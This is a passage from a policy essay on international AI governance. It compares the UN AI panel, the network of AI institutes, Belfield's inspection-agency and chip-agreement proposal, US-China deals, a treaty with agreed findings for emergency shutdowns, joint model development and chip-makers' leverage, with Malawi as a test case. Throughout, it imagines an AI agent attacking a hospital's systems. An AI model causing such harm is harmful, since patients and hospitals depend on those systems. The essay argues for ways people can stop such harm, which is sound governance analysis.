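In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, where nearly every country has a seat, created a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. Neither can accept an emergency request or order a shutdown. The panel could still help a later treaty by establishing which warning signs experts accept.

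Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of national AI institutes in November 2024. Kenya, the United States and Britain joined, but China did not. The institutes work together on methods for testing models, and in late 2025 they renamed the network to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Kenya's officials can therefore call colleagues in Washington and London, who might confirm that a model was behaving dangerously, but the network gives those colleagues no power to shut it down.

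### An inspection agency that controls access to chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to build on this network. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Belfield describes four institutions:

- National regulators would require companies to give notice of very large training runs, and later perhaps to get approval for them.
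- An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and check that each country's regulator applied them.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that met those safeguards import the most advanced chips.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models jointly.

Belfield describes one way an auditor could check for undeclared training runs without seeing what a data centre is computing. The auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Regulators would then halt any run that broke the rules.

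Most countries would lose access to chips if they refused, which is a much stronger incentive than anything in the Manchester Compact. The threat would work on the Emirates or Malaysia, but much less well on the United States, whose companies design the chips and whose officials would presumably help run the embargo. The nuclear agency has a similar weakness. When its board finds a violation, it reports to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action.

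The proposal also mainly covers training and release. It might prevent a dangerous model from reaching the public, but stopping an agent already attacking a hospital would require a faster procedure. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

Supplying chips only to countries whose regulators meet the standards of Belfield's agency could also create a new risk of cut-offs. A poor country might want chips for its hospitals but be unable to afford such a regulator. The agency could help pay for one as part of its second task, promoting research and sharing AI's benefits. Without that help, the rule would do the most harm to countries that have never trained a dangerous model.

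### A deal between the United States and China

Since the United States and China host nearly all frontier models, some proposals begin with an agreement between the two. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each. But a government that expects its rival to keep racing has reason to race too, even if it would prefer that both slowed down. Wagman (2026) therefore proposes, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that limits on both development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited.

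*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to today's useful applications. An international body would help coordinate, but the United States and China would do most of the checking with their own intelligence services.

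In all these plans, the two main host states would decide when to trigger a shutdown. That could still help a distant state, because each host would have a strong reason to notice when the other broke the deal. If Kenya could show that an American model had crossed an agreed warning threshold, China might take up the complaint, and Washington would find China harder to ignore than Kenya. This would work only if the thresholds covered harm in other countries. The Center for American Progress suggests that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow down, but they could easily define it to cover only threats to themselves.

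States with frontier developers could also agree to keep the most capable models from everyone else. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reprints Dean Ball's questions about who would decide that the conditions for ending a pause had been met, and whether the United States would have to stop its investors and researchers from moving to third countries. Those countries could be pressured to limit their own data centres without having taken part in the negotiations.

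So far the United States and China have only agreed to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* counts a discussion of AI safety among the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but warns that disputes over intent, access and verification could derail it.

### A treaty with agreed findings

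None of these proposals would require a host state to stop a particular system because it was hurting people in another country. A treaty could require this if its members agreed in advance on the facts that would trigger the duty. For an attack on a hospital, the facts might be that an AI agent has disabled medical systems, that its requests come from identified machines or accounts, and that it is still active. If technical experts from several countries checked the evidence and confirmed it, the host state would have to get the account suspended within, say, two hours, and could dispute the finding afterwards.

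The Chemical Weapons Convention works in a similar way. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes against it within 12 hours, so the accused state cannot block it alone. The United States and China both accepted this rule, so they might accept something like it for AI. But no member has ever used the procedure, so nobody knows how either country would react to such an inspection.

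A treaty would also have to protect people who depend on a model. Suspending one account could be nearly automatic, but withdrawing a model from everyone should require a wider vote, an end date and advice from countries whose hospitals use it. Members could promise not to withdraw a model over a trade dispute. An exception for national security would be hard to avoid, and a host state could abuse it.

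For the shutdown power to be dependable, a state's refusal to use it would need to have consequences. One option is a compensation fund like the one for victims of oil spills from tankers, which is financed by companies that receive oil by sea. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with higher payments for those in states that had ignored a confirmed finding. Victims would get money without having to sue in an American court, and developers would have a reason to want their government to comply.

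Such a treaty is unlikely in the near future because the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote. A president could sign a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it just as easily.

| Proposal | Who could trigger a stop | Does harm abroad count? | Would a distant state learn in time? | What refusal would cost the host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
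| Contact points and request forms | The host state | Yes, as a reason to ask | Yes, if the host must warn affected states | A record that it knew |
| Manchester Compact | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly, from developers' reports | Embarrassment |
| International agency and chip agreement | National regulators, mostly during training | Through safety standards | Probably not during an attack | Access to chips, except for the United States |
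| US-China deal | The two governments | Only if they agree that it does | Only if they share what they know | The other side's restraint |
| Treaty with agreed findings | A panel from several countries | Yes | Yes, as a member | Whatever penalty members accept |

### Why the host states object

Host states have reason to worry that incident reports could reveal weaknesses attackers have not yet found, and that a hostile government could invent an attack to get an American company's customer suspended. A procedure can reduce the first danger by sending technical details only to the operator and the victim. It can reduce the second by limiting the fastest shutdowns to single accounts, so that a false report does limited damage before someone corrects it.

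Washington's most common objection is about China. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying that "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, while US courts and officials would make American companies obey. It compares China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is less absolute. It judges that Beijing cares more about catching up than about terrorists getting dangerous models, but accepts that the United States will eventually need Chinese cooperation against that danger.

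AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) supports a deal between the United States and China, and proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies in both countries, which would not require new technology. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that even a slowdown in the United States alone would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will not accept permanent second place and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions.

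Comprehensive audits seem hard to achieve when each government suspects the other of spying, and a company could work secretly at an undeclared site. The sceptics are probably right that neither country will slow down based on a promise alone.

But most of this dispute is about slowing the development of AI. Suspending an account that is being used to attack a hospital in Nairobi would barely affect the pace of development. It is also easier to verify than a slowdown, because the hospital can usually tell whether the attack has ended. Distant states would therefore do better to ask for a separate agreement on emergency stops than to wait for the United States and China to settle how fast AI should advance.

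American opposition to new oversight bodies is harder to answer because it does not depend on China's conduct. An emergency procedure could at least use existing contacts between governments instead of creating a new body. American companies may also help. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a July appeal in which more than a thousand AI company employees called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

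### Building a model together

A country that cannot get a dependable promise could try to reduce its need for one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea build frontier models jointly. It compares this with three other ways to get advanced AI. Buying closed models leaves a country at risk of being cut off, open models lag behind the frontier, and separate national companies duplicate one another's costs. The paper concludes that only a partnership would give its members competitive models and guaranteed access at a cost they could afford.

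Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, on a computing cluster worth more than $20 billion. In the October 2025 figures they use, known clusters in the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips, compared with 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. They suggest that the partners could make up for this gap with focused research and more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did.

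They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, so it is a better guide to how many might be persuaded to return than to how many are available now.

The timetable looks optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. In June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun. Until the sites are built, the partnership would have to rent chips, which Abecassis and colleagues warn would create new vulnerabilities.

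If the project succeeded, its members' hospitals could keep using a capable model during a dispute with Washington. The project would also give members a tool for defending themselves against an attack by an American or Chinese model, though it would not stop the attack. Members would become host states themselves, with the power to shut down their model or cut off other countries' access to it. Before the first model is finished, while the founders still want support, countries outside the partnership could ask for an emergency procedure and a promise of continued service.

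### Compute coalitions and national programmes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a loose network of democracies, led by the United States, that would speed up investment in one another's data centres, do safety research together and secure the supply of chips and minerals. It would need no formal structure. Members would gain local data centres that their officials could inspect and, in an emergency, close. But they would still depend on the United States, because the network would have no rule against another withdrawal like the one in June.

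Brookings suggested "managed interdependence" in February 2026, in which a country accepts that it cannot make everything itself and tries to spread its dependence among several partners. For example, a health ministry could use suppliers under different governments and keep a downloaded model as a backup. This is realistic and fairly cheap, but it protects only against cut-offs.

National compute programmes offer more control but cost more. India, for example, has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that governments should offer faster permits and grid connections instead of public money. Because delay is so expensive for data centres, a government that can save a company a year could ask for a lot in return, such as regular shutdown drills and guaranteed service for local hospitals.

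Buying a "sovereign" service from an American company is easier, but Stanford HAI found that this often shifts a country's dependence rather than ending it. A ministry should ask the seller what would keep working if the US government ordered the company to stop all support without notice.

### Could the chip-making countries bargain for a say?

The United States depends on a few other countries for advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory those chips use. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has at least six manufacturers.

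China has shown that this kind of leverage can work. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, minerals that many industries need. Within weeks the Chinese and American presidents agreed to a truce, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to more Chinese companies. The US government can evidently change its export policy quickly when a shortage threatens American industry.

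The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would find it harder to do the same. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate if the Netherlands withheld them. Withholding them would also hurt factories in Taiwan and South Korea before it affected any American data centre. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and all three countries earn a lot from selling to American companies.

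They also could not use this power during an attack, because a Dutch threat to stop deliveries would not make anyone suspend an account that night. They would have to bargain beforehand. If the three governments acted together, they could ask for a seat on the panel that confirms incidents, equal weight for harm abroad, and notice before a model becomes unavailable. These are modest requests, and the United States might well agree to them to keep its suppliers content. It would probably reject a demand for a veto over shutdown orders.

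The three governments might also bargain only for themselves. Other countries would benefit if the terms covered every affected state, but the three would have little reason to use their influence on behalf of a hospital in Malawi unless someone persuaded them to.

### A country with nothing to trade

Malawi has no frontier developer, no chip industry and a small market. It could still gain something from each route, as long as richer countries did not write the terms only for themselves.

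| Route | What Malawi could gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points and request forms | A direct line to the host state | The host state refuses |
| Manchester Compact | Incident reports and help with testing models | Only members receive them |
| International agency and chip agreement | Safer models and a share of the benefits | Malawi cannot afford the safeguards it needs to import chips |
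| US-China deal | Less risk from future models | The two governments withhold useful models |
| Treaty with agreed findings | A right to an emergency stop, and perhaps compensation | The main host states do not join |
| Joint development | Another supplier | Members serve themselves first |
| Compute coalition | Cheaper services from neighbouring countries | A neighbour can also cut Malawi off |
| Bargaining by chip-making countries | Any rule that covers all affected states | The chip-making countries bargain only for themselves |

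A poor country may lose access to frontier models even without a shutdown order. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that American officials are considering whether to limit these models to selected trusted partners. Malawi would have trouble becoming one, while attackers might still steal or copy the restricted models.

Contact points are the easiest of these for Malawi to obtain, because host states give up little by providing them. The African Union has been a member of the G20 since 2023, so it could ask on behalf of all its members for a shared emergency desk, copies of incident reports and notice of withdrawals. The desk could keep a few technical experts on call for countries that have none. If Malawi's hospitals came under attack, those experts could help trace the account used in it and send Washington a request naming that account. An American official could then grant the request without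 shutting down the model for anyone else.
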